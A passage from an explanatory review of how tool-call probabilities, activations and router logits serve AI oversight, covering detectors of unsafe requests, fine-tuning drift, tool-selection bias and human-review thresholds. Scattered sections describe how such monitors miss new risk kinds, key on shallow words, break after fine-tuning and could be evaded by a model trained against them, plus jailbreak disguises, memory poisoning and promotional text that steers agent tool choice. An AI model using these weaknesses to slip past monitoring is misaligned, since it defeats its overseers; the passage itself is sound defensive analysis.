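At high stakes, an agent that relied on the raw probabilities did worse than one that never used a tool. Recalibration prevented those losses, but its gain of zero suggests that almost no call then had a high enough probability to be executed. MICE did only slightly better. An agent that executed every correct call and no others would score the share of calls that were correct, which was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 based on the study's low-risk results. MICE achieved about a quarter of that possible gain at medium stakes and less than a tenth at high stakes. On tools missing from its training data, it did no better than recalibration. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched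 a reference from GPT-3.5, so some harmless variants probably counted as errors.

The raw product is more useful for ranking calls by risk. Ye and colleagues found that it had an average AUROC of 0.76 on a mix of four kinds of request. The entropy of ten sampled calls scored 0.72, asking the model whether its call was right scored 0.68, and counting the tokens in the call scored 0.61. The token-count result suggests that a little of the signal may come from longer calls going wrong more often.

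Results also depend on which probability the system logs. Wu and colleagues tried several on the same benchmark:

| AUROC for wrong calls | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the name the model wrote | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Margin between the two most probable full names | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Computing the margin requires scoring every tool's name, which takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt. The margin would also be zero for the hospital's two search engines, even though either would be a good choice. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all on one kind of tool list. Predicting errors from the kind of list alone gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, so the models' scores may partly reflect differences between lists.

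Some errors produce no tool probability because the model skips the tool and makes up its output, as *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes. The paper's detector, which reads the model's activations, detected tool-calling errors with up to 86.4% accuracy, though accuracy depends heavily on how common errors are in the test.

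Averaging token probabilities over a whole run can hide a tool choice that the model gave low probability. One baseline in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) takes the average probability of all the tokens an agent generates before it submits its work, then recalibrates that average. In a run of 5,000 tokens, lowering the probability of each token in a three-token tool name from 0.95 to 0.30 lowers the average by only 0.0004.

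The results on predicting wrong tool calls come from open models with at most 12 billion parameters, mostly tested on single requests, so they are weak evidence about large commercial agents that make dozens of calls in a row.

#### Confidence after a search and after running code

Once a tool has returned a result, the agent may also state its confidence in the final answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how the type of tool affects that confidence. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use them, and one trained to use them. The table gives the average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

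| Confidence in wrong answers | No tools | Prompted to use tools | Trained to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA, with search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024, with code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| MATH-500, with code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because search results are noisy but look like evidence, while running code gives definite feedback. Their experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics. Testing both tools on the same questions would help.

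The measure also excludes correct answers. On Natural Questions, training with search raised the model's accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%, so the gap between its average confidence and accuracy probably narrowed even as its confidence in wrong answers rose. A confidence of 0.87 in wrong answers is still far too high, even if code helped to lower it.

To reduce the overconfidence, the researchers trained search agents with a reward for accurate confidence. Under the usual reward, $z-(c-z)^2$, a right answer with a confidence of zero earns no more than a wrong one with a confidence of zero. Their version separates the two:

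$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-c)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, c^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, the agent still does best by stating its true chance of being right. Across the reward designs, this kind of training reduced ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% in relative terms.

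### What changes which tool the model picks

To learn what influences a choice, researchers change the tool list and see whether the model picks differently. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, built ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and gave seven models 100 requests per group. Each request ran five times, so that every tool came first once. With $K$ tools and selection shares $P_i$, they measured bias as

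$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

which is the share of calls that would have to move to make the split even. If one of five tools gets 55% of the calls and the others get 15%, 10%, 10% and 10%, $\delta$ is 0.35. Across the models, the average bias towards particular tools was 0.25 to 0.37, and the bias towards particular positions was 0.17 to 0.50. Models tended to rely on position when they had no strong preference between the tools.

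A tool's description affected the choice more than its name did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved 34% of the calls on average. Similarity between the request and the description was the best predictor of a tool's share of calls, but a model using seven features of the tools explained less than 40% of the variation. Training can also change which tool a model chooses. Qwen3-8B chose one language-detection service 0.6% of the time, and 12.8% of the time after further training on text full of references to that service.

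#### Praise and position

Providers often write the descriptions of their own tools, so they have a reason to advertise. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools and required them to call exactly one from each pair. Adding four kinds of praise, such as "world-class", to a tool's description raised its share of calls by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a checkable specification raised the share about as much as adding a single superlative.

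Position had an even larger effect. When two tools had identical descriptions, the one listed first had a share of about 86% and the other about 14%, a difference of 72 percentage points. In earlier exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead favoured the tool listed second. A high probability for the first tool on a list may therefore have little to do with the request.

Praise sometimes led a model to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. When one tool's numeric limit was too small, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file, nano chose it 51% of the time with praise and 16% without. When the limit was a region or language, nano never made this mistake. Wang separated these cases only after seeing the data, and the numeric result covers four applications. Putting the limits in structured fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of that gain came from removing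 the praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time when the limits were in ordinary prose without praise.

#### Distractors and certified bounds

Registries also contain tools that look official but don't work. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, had a language model invent such tools and revise them over ten rounds, using the agent's previous choice as feedback. A trial succeeded only if the agent made a satisfactory choice in every round. From 1,000 trials, they calculated an upper bound on the true success rate with 95% confidence.

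The bound was about 0.20 for misleading tools and for near-duplicates of the right tool. The four models had accuracies of 0.71 to 0.77 on the original tools, but these aren't directly comparable with the bound, because accuracy measures one choice and the bound covers ten. A fairer measure of the damage is the drop in the bound for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.81 with no added tools to 0.50 after one round. The certificate applies only to the kind of tools that this generator produces, and it doesn't measure how often such tools appear in a real registry.

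Most of these experiments count which tool the model picked instead of recording how each tool's probability changed. They are strong evidence that descriptions and order influence selection, but they don't show how well the logged probability reflects that influence. To check a single call, an investigator can shuffle the tool list or swap two descriptions and compare the probabilities before and after.

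### Finding and changing the choice inside the model

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* studies how a model decides whether to call a tool at all. The researchers collected 500 pairs of coding requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", made Qwen3-8B answer in text instead of calling a tool. They computed a direction by averaging the difference in layer 24 activations between the two requests in each pair, using 300 of the pairs. On the other 200, adding this direction always produced a call, and subtracting it always prevented one.

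Those results were perfect partly because the chosen pairs all had a decision that one word could flip. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding the direction produced calls in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.5%. This is good evidence that the direction also influences the decision outside the original examples, though less reliably.

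Much of the model's tendency to call tools came from the prompt's format template. The model almost never called a tool without it. When the prompt included the template but no tool descriptions or role instructions, the probability of starting a call was close to 1, even for requests that only needed discussion. A high call probability can therefore reflect how the developer wrote the prompt more than what the user needs.

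*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) also used steering to increase and reduce tool use in five models. But the activations at tool calls did not align closely with the steering direction, and different tools involved largely different features. Steering can therefore work without revealing a single "use a tool" signal.

The choice between tools is harder to locate. Wu and colleagues averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool, then used the difference between two averages to steer the model from one tool to the other. In eight models, this produced the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs, while random directions did so in at most three of 210. At the last layer, steering worked no better than directly raising the score of the name's first token, so we learn little from it about how the model chooses. But in the middle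 layers of three models, steering worked better than a direction designed only to raise that score, so part of the choice is made before the model prepares to write the name.

Predicting the tool from activations is weaker evidence. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well, so the activations might reflect only the topic of the request.

Steering a model towards the right tool may not make it choose for the right reason. *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) edited the activations of Qwen3.5-27B on tasks where times or permissions determined the correct choice. One kind of edit raised the number of correct choices from 35 to 119 out of 128. When the same facts and identifiers were recombined, the gain disappeared, and the model more often picked identifiers that had been correct before. The edits had changed which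 target the model selected without making it apply the rule more generally.

### The reasoning before the call

Many agents write out their reasoning before they call a tool, and the logged probability depends on that text. If $r$ is a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of the tool before any reasoning is

$$P(\text{tool} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{tool} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

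Suppose the hospital runs the same question ten times. Six runs end with a search and four with the calculator, each at a probability of 0.99. Each choice looks nearly certain in the log, but the chance of a search was only about 0.6. Answer tokens showed the same kind of saturation in the reasoning-swap experiment, and Kumaran avoided it by measuring some reasoning models' confidence 95% of the way through their reasoning. For tools, it is simpler to run the question several times and count the choices.

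The choice may not come from the written reasoning either. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained simple classifiers on two reasoning models' activations from just before the reasoning began. The best classifiers predicted, with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks, whether a model would call a tool. More than 80% of their predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning, so the reasoning may still change some decisions.

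Steering along this early direction flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. In one case, a user asked for a song but the only tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it produced an argument that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response. Fluent reasoning can therefore accompany a choice that an outside intervention caused. Because the steering continued while the model wrote, this result doesn't show that the early state alone determines the choice.

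### The tools that never reached the list

In the experiments by Yeon and colleagues, a search component ranked about 300 tools and listed only the best ten in the prompt. The model's probabilities therefore cover only those ten. If the dose calculator ranks eleventh, a guideline search engine may get a probability of 0.95 because the list contains nothing better.

Near-duplicates pushed the right tool off the list in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. A better list would solve only part of the problem. In the test with misleading tools, guaranteeing a suitable tool a place on the list raised the ten-round bound from 0.20 to only 0.43.

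Listing every tool avoids the missing-tool problem but makes the prompt long. In an example from *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the descriptions of 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens. If four of the tools suit a task, a random list of five has a 31% chance of including at least one of them, and a random list of 20 has an 83% chance. A search component that always includes a suitable tool is therefore much better than chance when it lists five tools, only somewhat better when it lists 20, and no better when it lists all 58.

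Repantis and colleagues conclude that agents should see fewer tools. Their calculation measures how much the search narrows the options, not how well a model chooses among them, and they didn't test the conclusion on agents. To investigate a particular call, the hospital would need a record of which tools were listed and in what order. The staff could then add the missing calculator, run the question again and see whether the chatbot still searches.

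## Oversight tools that already rely on these numbers

Someone investigating a single tool call can rerun the question and compare the results. A hospital that wants to check every request as it arrives needs software that reads a number and immediately refuses the request, calls a doctor or searches again. Researchers have built several such tools. How much evidence a tool needs depends on which of the four claims it relies on.

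| Tool | Number it reads | Claim it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router-logit detector | Router logits at the end of the prompt | Prediction | Accurate on familiar kinds of risk, poor on some new ones |
| RouteScan | Processor activity for each expert | Prediction | Accurate on matched pairs, with no comparison against keyword detection |
| Drift monitor | Change in routing after fine-tuning | Prediction for a warning, influence for a remedy | A strong correlation, but no test of routing alone |
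| Confidence threshold | Token-probability or stated confidence | Prediction | Depends on the model and the questions |
| Retrieval gate | Relevance score from a separate evaluator | Prediction | Informative on one data set, with poor transfer to science questions |
| Malware explanation | Router weights combined with scores for parts of a program | Influence and ranking | No test that isolates the router weights |

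All of these are research prototypes except confidence thresholds, which any developer can add to a product if the model supplies a confidence figure.

### Detecting unsafe requests from router logits

A harmless photograph and a harmless question can add up to a dangerous request. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, built a detector for requests that combine images and text. At the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, the detector collects the router logits from every mixture-of-experts layer. For Qwen3-VL-30B, this gives 6,144 numbers. A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

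$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ holds the logits on a common scale, $w$ holds one learned weight per logit, and $b$ is a constant. If the probability is at least 0.4, the system refuses the request. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

The researchers trained the detector on 1,000 examples of each of five combinations of safe and unsafe content, plus 200 ordinary questions about images. They then tested it on new examples of the same five combinations.

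| | Qwen3-VL alone | With detector | Kimi-VL alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe requests refused | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe requests answered: image and text safe separately | 50.5% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe requests answered: only the text unsafe | 15.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe requests answered: only the image unsafe | 84.5% | 14.5% | 93.0% | 13.5% |
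| Unsafe requests answered: both unsafe | 15.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Average error | 33.6% | 4.4% | 67.8% | 5.4% |

These figures cover the detector and the model together. The model may still refuse a request that the detector lets through, so the detector alone probably catches somewhat less than the table suggests.

With the detector in place, both models answered none of the unsafe requests in two other collections, without any retraining. But a detector that refused everything would produce the same result, and the researchers don't report how often it refused safe requests from those collections. The nearest check is a general exam with images, on which accuracy fell from 43% to 41.5% for Qwen and from 43% to 37% for Kimi. If the detector blocked easy and hard questions equally often, it refused about 3.5% of the exam questions for Qwen and 14% for Kimi, though chance may explain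 part of the difference.

A more demanding test left one kind of risk out of training. Without examples in which only the combination was unsafe, the share of such requests that Qwen answered rose from 2% to 32%. Without examples in which only the image was unsafe, the share for those requests rose from 14.5% to 83.4%, almost the same as with no detector. An operator would see no sign of this failure in the log, because the missed requests get low probabilities.

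### Why reading can work when steering does not

Yang and colleagues also tried to make the models safer by raising the router logits of experts associated with refusals. This barely helped, with the best setting reducing Qwen's average error from 33.6% to 32.1%. The experts they chose for steering also had almost no relation to the detector's weights.

These results are compatible because a detector requires only that the router's logits predict whether a request is dangerous, while steering requires that they influence whether the model refuses. The router computes its logits from the model's activations. If the activations contain signs that a request is dangerous, the logits will reflect those signs even if no expert uses them to produce a refusal. A classifier that read the final layer's activations directly had an average error of 5.3%, nearly as low as the router-logit detector's.

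The signs are also spread across many experts. A detector that read 64 randomly chosen experts per layer, half of the total, refused 6.2% of safe requests, compared with 5.5% for the full detector. Changing the logits of a few experts therefore leaves most of the information in place. The detector's weights are also a poor measure of how informative any one expert is, because a logistic regression can divide weight in many ways among inputs that carry the same information. An expert with a small weight may still be informative.

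Individual experts tend to be less informative than the whole routing pattern. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found that individual experts separated benign from harmful prompts only modestly, and that most experts processed both.

A detector can be accurate for shallow reasons. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that read a model's activations to spot malicious text. They found that the classifiers had learned trigger words and typical patterns of instruction, and that simple methods based on short sequences of words did about as well. This objection is harder to answer for text alone, but it applies less to part of the evidence from Yang and colleagues, because a detector can't rely on an obviously harmful word when a request's text and image are each harmless.

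### Reading routing from processor activity

An outside auditor may have to check a service without seeing what users write. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the auditor only a record of how hard the graphics processor worked on each expert while the model processed the prompt. The processor runs more threads for an expert that receives more tokens. On OLMoE, all 4,923 measurements of token and thread counts fell on a straight line, so thread counts are a good substitute for a routing log.

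RouteScan turns these counts into each expert's share of the work in its layer and adds summaries such as the share of experts used. A linear classifier then scores the request. In tests on four models and two types of processor, each using a collection of harmful prompts left out of training, the AUROC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999.

Each harmless example is a harmful prompt with the malicious words replaced and the phrasing kept. This stops the classifier from succeeding just because harmful prompts are longer or use a different sentence structure, but the replaced words remain the most obvious difference. If a harmful prompt is about making an explosive and its harmless version is about making a dessert, the router receives different tokens and may well send them to different experts, even if nothing in the model represents harm.

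Success on a new collection of harmful prompts doesn't rule out that the method detects words rather than intent, because such collections share much of their vocabulary. Lv and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, a classifier trained on the words alone. Another useful test would include harmless questions with violent words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmful requests in neutral language.

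Their tests on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, have a different problem, because the researchers added the disguise only to the harmful prompts and not to the harmless ones. The classifier could have recognised the disguise or the extra length rather than the harmful request, since longer prompts tend to use more experts. This makes the AUROC of 1.000 in several of these tests less impressive.

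The matched pairs show that processor activity predicts which version of a prompt the model received, but not that RouteScan detects more than keywords. Even a keyword detector could be useful to an auditor who is not allowed to read the text. But the processor data also reveals something about the text, which a hospital would want to know before handing over such records. On invented medical prompts, an attacker with the same data recovered no names, dates or clinical values, but a classifier could tell to some extent whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of 0.746 on types of scenario it was not trained on.

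### How often an alarm is right

Test sets usually contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does. In the main test by Yang and colleagues, four of the five categories were unsafe. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones, and that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
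| Requests | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 1,998 |

The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 0.045$$

or about 4.5%. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 2% to about 0.1%.

The router-logit results look worse under the same calculation. With the detector, Qwen refused 5.5% of safe requests and stopped about 96% of unsafe ones, on average over the four kinds. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, only 1.7% of Qwen's refusals would be justified, and only 0.8% of Kimi's.

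A detector like the one in the example can still be useful if an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. It flags 2,093 of 100,000 requests, few enough to run a slower and more expensive check on each. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones, so 69% of the final alarms would be right. The improvement would be smaller if both detectors reacted to the same words, because their mistakes would not be independent.

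Long sessions make false alarms more common. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that may be helping with cyberattacks. Its test set has 6,282 sessions, divided into an average of about 19 labelled pieces. If each piece of a harmless session had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 19 pieces would be

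$$1 - 0.98^{19} \approx 0.32$$

Because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session, the researchers set their threshold by the error rate per session, not per piece.

The harmless cases also have to resemble ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examined a detector for attacks that alter an agent's stored memories. The original false-alarm rate was measured on sessions in which an attack had failed. In 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models, the detector raised a false alarm 41.2% of the time. It raised none in 200 sessions with another model, so the rate depends heavily on how the model uses its memory.

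### Routing drift as a warning sign

Fine-tuning a model on new data can weaken its safeguards, even when the data are harmless. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, asked whether changes in routing reveal this. For a harmful instruction $x$, they measured drift as

$$d(x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}$$

where $p_i$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ before fine-tuning and $q_i$ the probability afterwards. Drift is zero if nothing has changed. With two experts, a shift from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.19.

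The researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,500 ordinary examples, and separately on 5,000 ordinary examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. In both cases, drift and the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely rose during training, and the two were strongly correlated. But almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated, so this is limited evidence that drift could distinguish a safe fine-tuning run from an unsafe one. Testing that would require comparing many finished runs with equal amounts of training.

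#### Penalising the drift

Kim and colleagues then added a drift penalty to the fine-tuning, using 100 harmful instructions. The table shows the share of unsafe responses after training on a task with harmful examples mixed in.

| | Summaries: ordinary fine-tuning | Summaries: with penalty | Database queries: ordinary fine-tuning | Database queries: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 62% | 5% | 64% | 17% |
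| Qwen1.5-MoE | 49% | 0% | 37% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 70% | 1% | 72% | 4% |

The penalty works well and added only about 2% to OLMoE's training time. It is less clear that it works because of routing. To reduce drift, training also has to change other parts of the model, including the activations that the router takes as input. Keeping those activations close to their original state might preserve refusals regardless of which experts ran.

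In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that can separate the two. They studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, rather than fine-tuning. Across 16 versions of OLMoE, routing drift correlated at 0.907 with the loss in prediction quality. The researchers then ran the full-precision model but forced it to use the experts that the 4-bit version had chosen.

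| OLMoE | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 2.2767 |
| Full precision, with the 4-bit version's choice of experts | 2.2790 |
| 4-bit version | 2.3633 |

The different choice of experts accounted for only 2.7% of the damage. As a control, forcing the full-precision model to follow its own original choices did not change its loss. Drift therefore predicted the damage very well but caused almost none of it. Keeping the routers at full precision and compressing the rest reduced drift by 20% but made the loss slightly worse.

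This result comes from one model and concerns general prediction quality, not safety. Most of the changes were swaps between the experts ranked eighth and ninth, whereas fine-tuning may change the top-ranked ones. Still, the result shows why a correlation of 0.9 isn't enough to establish that preventing drift prevents harm. A similar test for fine-tuning would run the fine-tuned model with the original model's choice of experts and check whether the refusals came back.

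Drift only has to be predictive to work as a warning sign. Measuring it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write any answers. But it requires a set of harmful instructions, and letting the model answer them would test its safeguards directly.

*Router Drift Control* (2026) uses a related number during reinforcement learning. It measures drift, which is how much a model's routing changes between generating a response and training on it. Leaving out the responses with the most drift made training more stable and improved results on validation questions.

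#### What happens to a detector when the model changes

Kim and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, where the router-logit detector also reads its inputs, so their results suggest that even harmless fine-tuning would change those inputs. Quantization changes them too. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B replaced an average of 0.80 of the eight experts selected per token in each layer. Neither study measured how much accuracy a detector loses as a result, so an operator would have to retest it after fine-tuning or quantization. Training can affect confidence more severely. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, high confidence before reasoning came to predict failure.

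A model trained against a signal might also learn to improve the signal without improving the behaviour behind it. Training with the drift penalty did improve behaviour, but the signal and the behaviour didn't always move together closely enough for the signal to replace a direct test. OLMoE still answered 17% of harmful requests unsafely after training on database queries. In the experiment with full-precision routers, the signal improved while the outcome got worse, although that experiment involved compression and no training. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues trained a model to evade their detector, so their accuracy figures don't apply to a model that has learned to do so.

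### Thresholds for calling a human

A confidence threshold can send uncertain answers to a person. Suppose that a doctor's review costs $r$, an uncaught error costs $L$, and the doctor catches every error. If the confidence $c$ is well calibrated, the hospital should ask for a review when the expected cost of an error is larger than the cost of the review:

$$(1 - c)\,L > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

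If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold for skipping review is 0.98. Using that threshold requires good calibration at the very top of the confidence scale. If answers at 0.98 were right only 80% of the time, each one that skipped review would cost, on average, ten times as much as a review.

A hospital with limited staff could instead review the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. This requires discrimination but not calibration, and it keeps the doctors' workload steady. But a larger share of errors will get through on a day with unusually hard questions.

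Both rules depend only on the prediction claim, because the software, not the model, decides whether to abstain. The evidence that confidence drives a model's own decision to abstain would matter if the hospital relied on an instruction such as "decline if you are less than 98% sure", which works only if the model's internal state affects what it does.

### Gates on retrieved passages

Corrective retrieval checks the search engine's passages before they reach the language model. A separate small language model, trained for this task, scores each passage from −1 to 1 for relevance to the question. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt such a system with freely available parts and tested it on 1,385 questions about little-known people, places and works.

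If at least one passage scores above 0.59, the system keeps the useful parts of the passages. If all of them score below −0.99, it discards them. Otherwise, it is meant to add results from another search. The thresholds are highly asymmetric, so the system discards the passages only when the evaluator rates every one as almost certainly irrelevant.

| What the gate decided | Questions | Correct answers |
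|---|---|---|
| Keep the passages | 754 | 78.1% |
| Unsure, without the further search | 379 | 19.3% |
| Discard the passages | 252 | 36.1% |

A high score is a good sign that the answer will be right. Lower scores are misleading, because the system answered more accurately when it discarded the passages than when it was unsure. Some of these differences come from the questions themselves. For example, a model may answer questions about countries well with or without a good passage.

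Yalavarthi compares the 78.1% with the 51.4% that an ordinary system achieved on all the questions, but the gate may have selected the easier ones. The fairer comparison is over the full set, where the gate raised accuracy from 51.4% to 54.4% in a single run. Adding a Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the unsure cases to 23.0%, but this is hard to reconcile with the reported total for that version, which was lower, at 53.2%.

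The gate also failed on some kinds of question, which an average doesn't show. On 40 questions about people's religion, it most often kept the passages, but only 5% of all the answers were right. On school science questions, it gave an uncertain result 88.3% of the time, so it hardly separated good passages from bad ones. Accuracy on these questions was similar with the gate (85.2%) and without it (84.8%), probably because the language model could already answer them without the passages.

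Yalavarthi calculated Shapley values for the words in nine examples to see what the evaluator responds to. Matching names raised the score most. A correct document about who directed *Titanic* got a low score, and part of the title counted heavily against it. Nine examples can't establish a general rule, but an evaluator that mainly matches names would explain the trouble with science questions. A hospital that adopted such a gate would need to choose new thresholds using its own questions. Passing the gate, like being cited, would not show that a passage shaped the answer.

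### Malware explanations weighted by the router

The tools described so far try to predict something. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) uses router weights to explain a decision, which requires more evidence than prediction does.

Their model isn't a language model. It represents a program as a graph whose edges are possible jumps from one block of code to another, and classifies the program as malicious or benign. Six experts summarise the graph in different ways, such as by averages or by extreme values. A router picks two of them, and the verdict comes from the weighted sum of their outputs. To explain the verdict, the system scores how much each edge $j$ mattered to each selected expert $i$ and combines the scores with the same router weights $\alpha_i$:

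$$\beta_j = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \beta_{i,j}$$

As in the mixture-of-experts reward models, no later layer can cancel an expert's contribution, but an expert with a large weight may still contribute little. Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.7 and favours "malicious" by 0.2, and another has a weight of 0.3 and favours it by 3.0. Their contributions are 0.14 and 0.90. The method allows users to put each expert's edge scores on a common scale before combining them. If each expert's scores add up to 1, the first expert's edges receive 70% of the credit, although that expert contributes only 13% of the result.

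The formula also treats the router weights as fixed. But the router takes the same graph as input, so removing an edge could change which experts it selects, and the edge scores don't include that effect.

The researchers tested the explanations by deleting the highest-scoring edges to see whether the verdict changed, and by keeping only those edges to see whether it stayed the same. A model that selected two experts and balanced their use did best. These tests provide intervention evidence about the edges, but they compared five separately trained models, so they don't show that router weights improve an explanation. Showing that would require explaining the same model's verdicts twice, once with the router weights and once with equal weights.

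Routing also improves accuracy only slightly. The best model classified 93.6% of the 156 test programs correctly, compared with 92.3% for one that weighted all six experts equally, a difference of two programs.

### Production systems and outside access

The best-documented work on production systems uses activations, not router weights or attention. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini models to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. They add little computation because the model already computes the activations. The main difficulty was that classifiers trained on short inputs failed on long ones. The cyber-misuse monitor also reads activations, and its data include sessions from real deployments.

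Both depend only on the prediction claim and face the same problems as the router-logit detector when inputs change. They also suggest that a provider with full access to its model has little reason to use only router logits, since Yang and colleagues found the same information in the activations.

Outside users see much less. According to OpenAI's developer reference, the extra data they can request with a response includes the log probabilities of output tokens and the results of a file search, but no attention or router weights. The model's reasoning is available only in encrypted form. A customer could therefore set a threshold on token probabilities or check which passages a search returned, but couldn't build a router-logit detector.

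Even token probabilities are not always available. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted to use them to measure confidence in classification labels got an empty list whenever the request also required answers in a fixed data format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a request that worked with GPT-5.4 failed with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* lost the probabilities after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, and a reply said that reasoning models had not offered them since o1-preview. These are users' reports about particular models, and access may differ for newer ones.

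A threshold can therefore stop working because of a new model or a change of format, even if the probabilities predict errors as well as before. If the change leaves values missing, software that treats a missing value as high confidence would let every answer through. If the hospital runs an open model on its own computers, it can log and test all of these numbers. With a hosted model, it may have only the model's stated confidence, the retrieved passages and whatever else the provider chooses to report.
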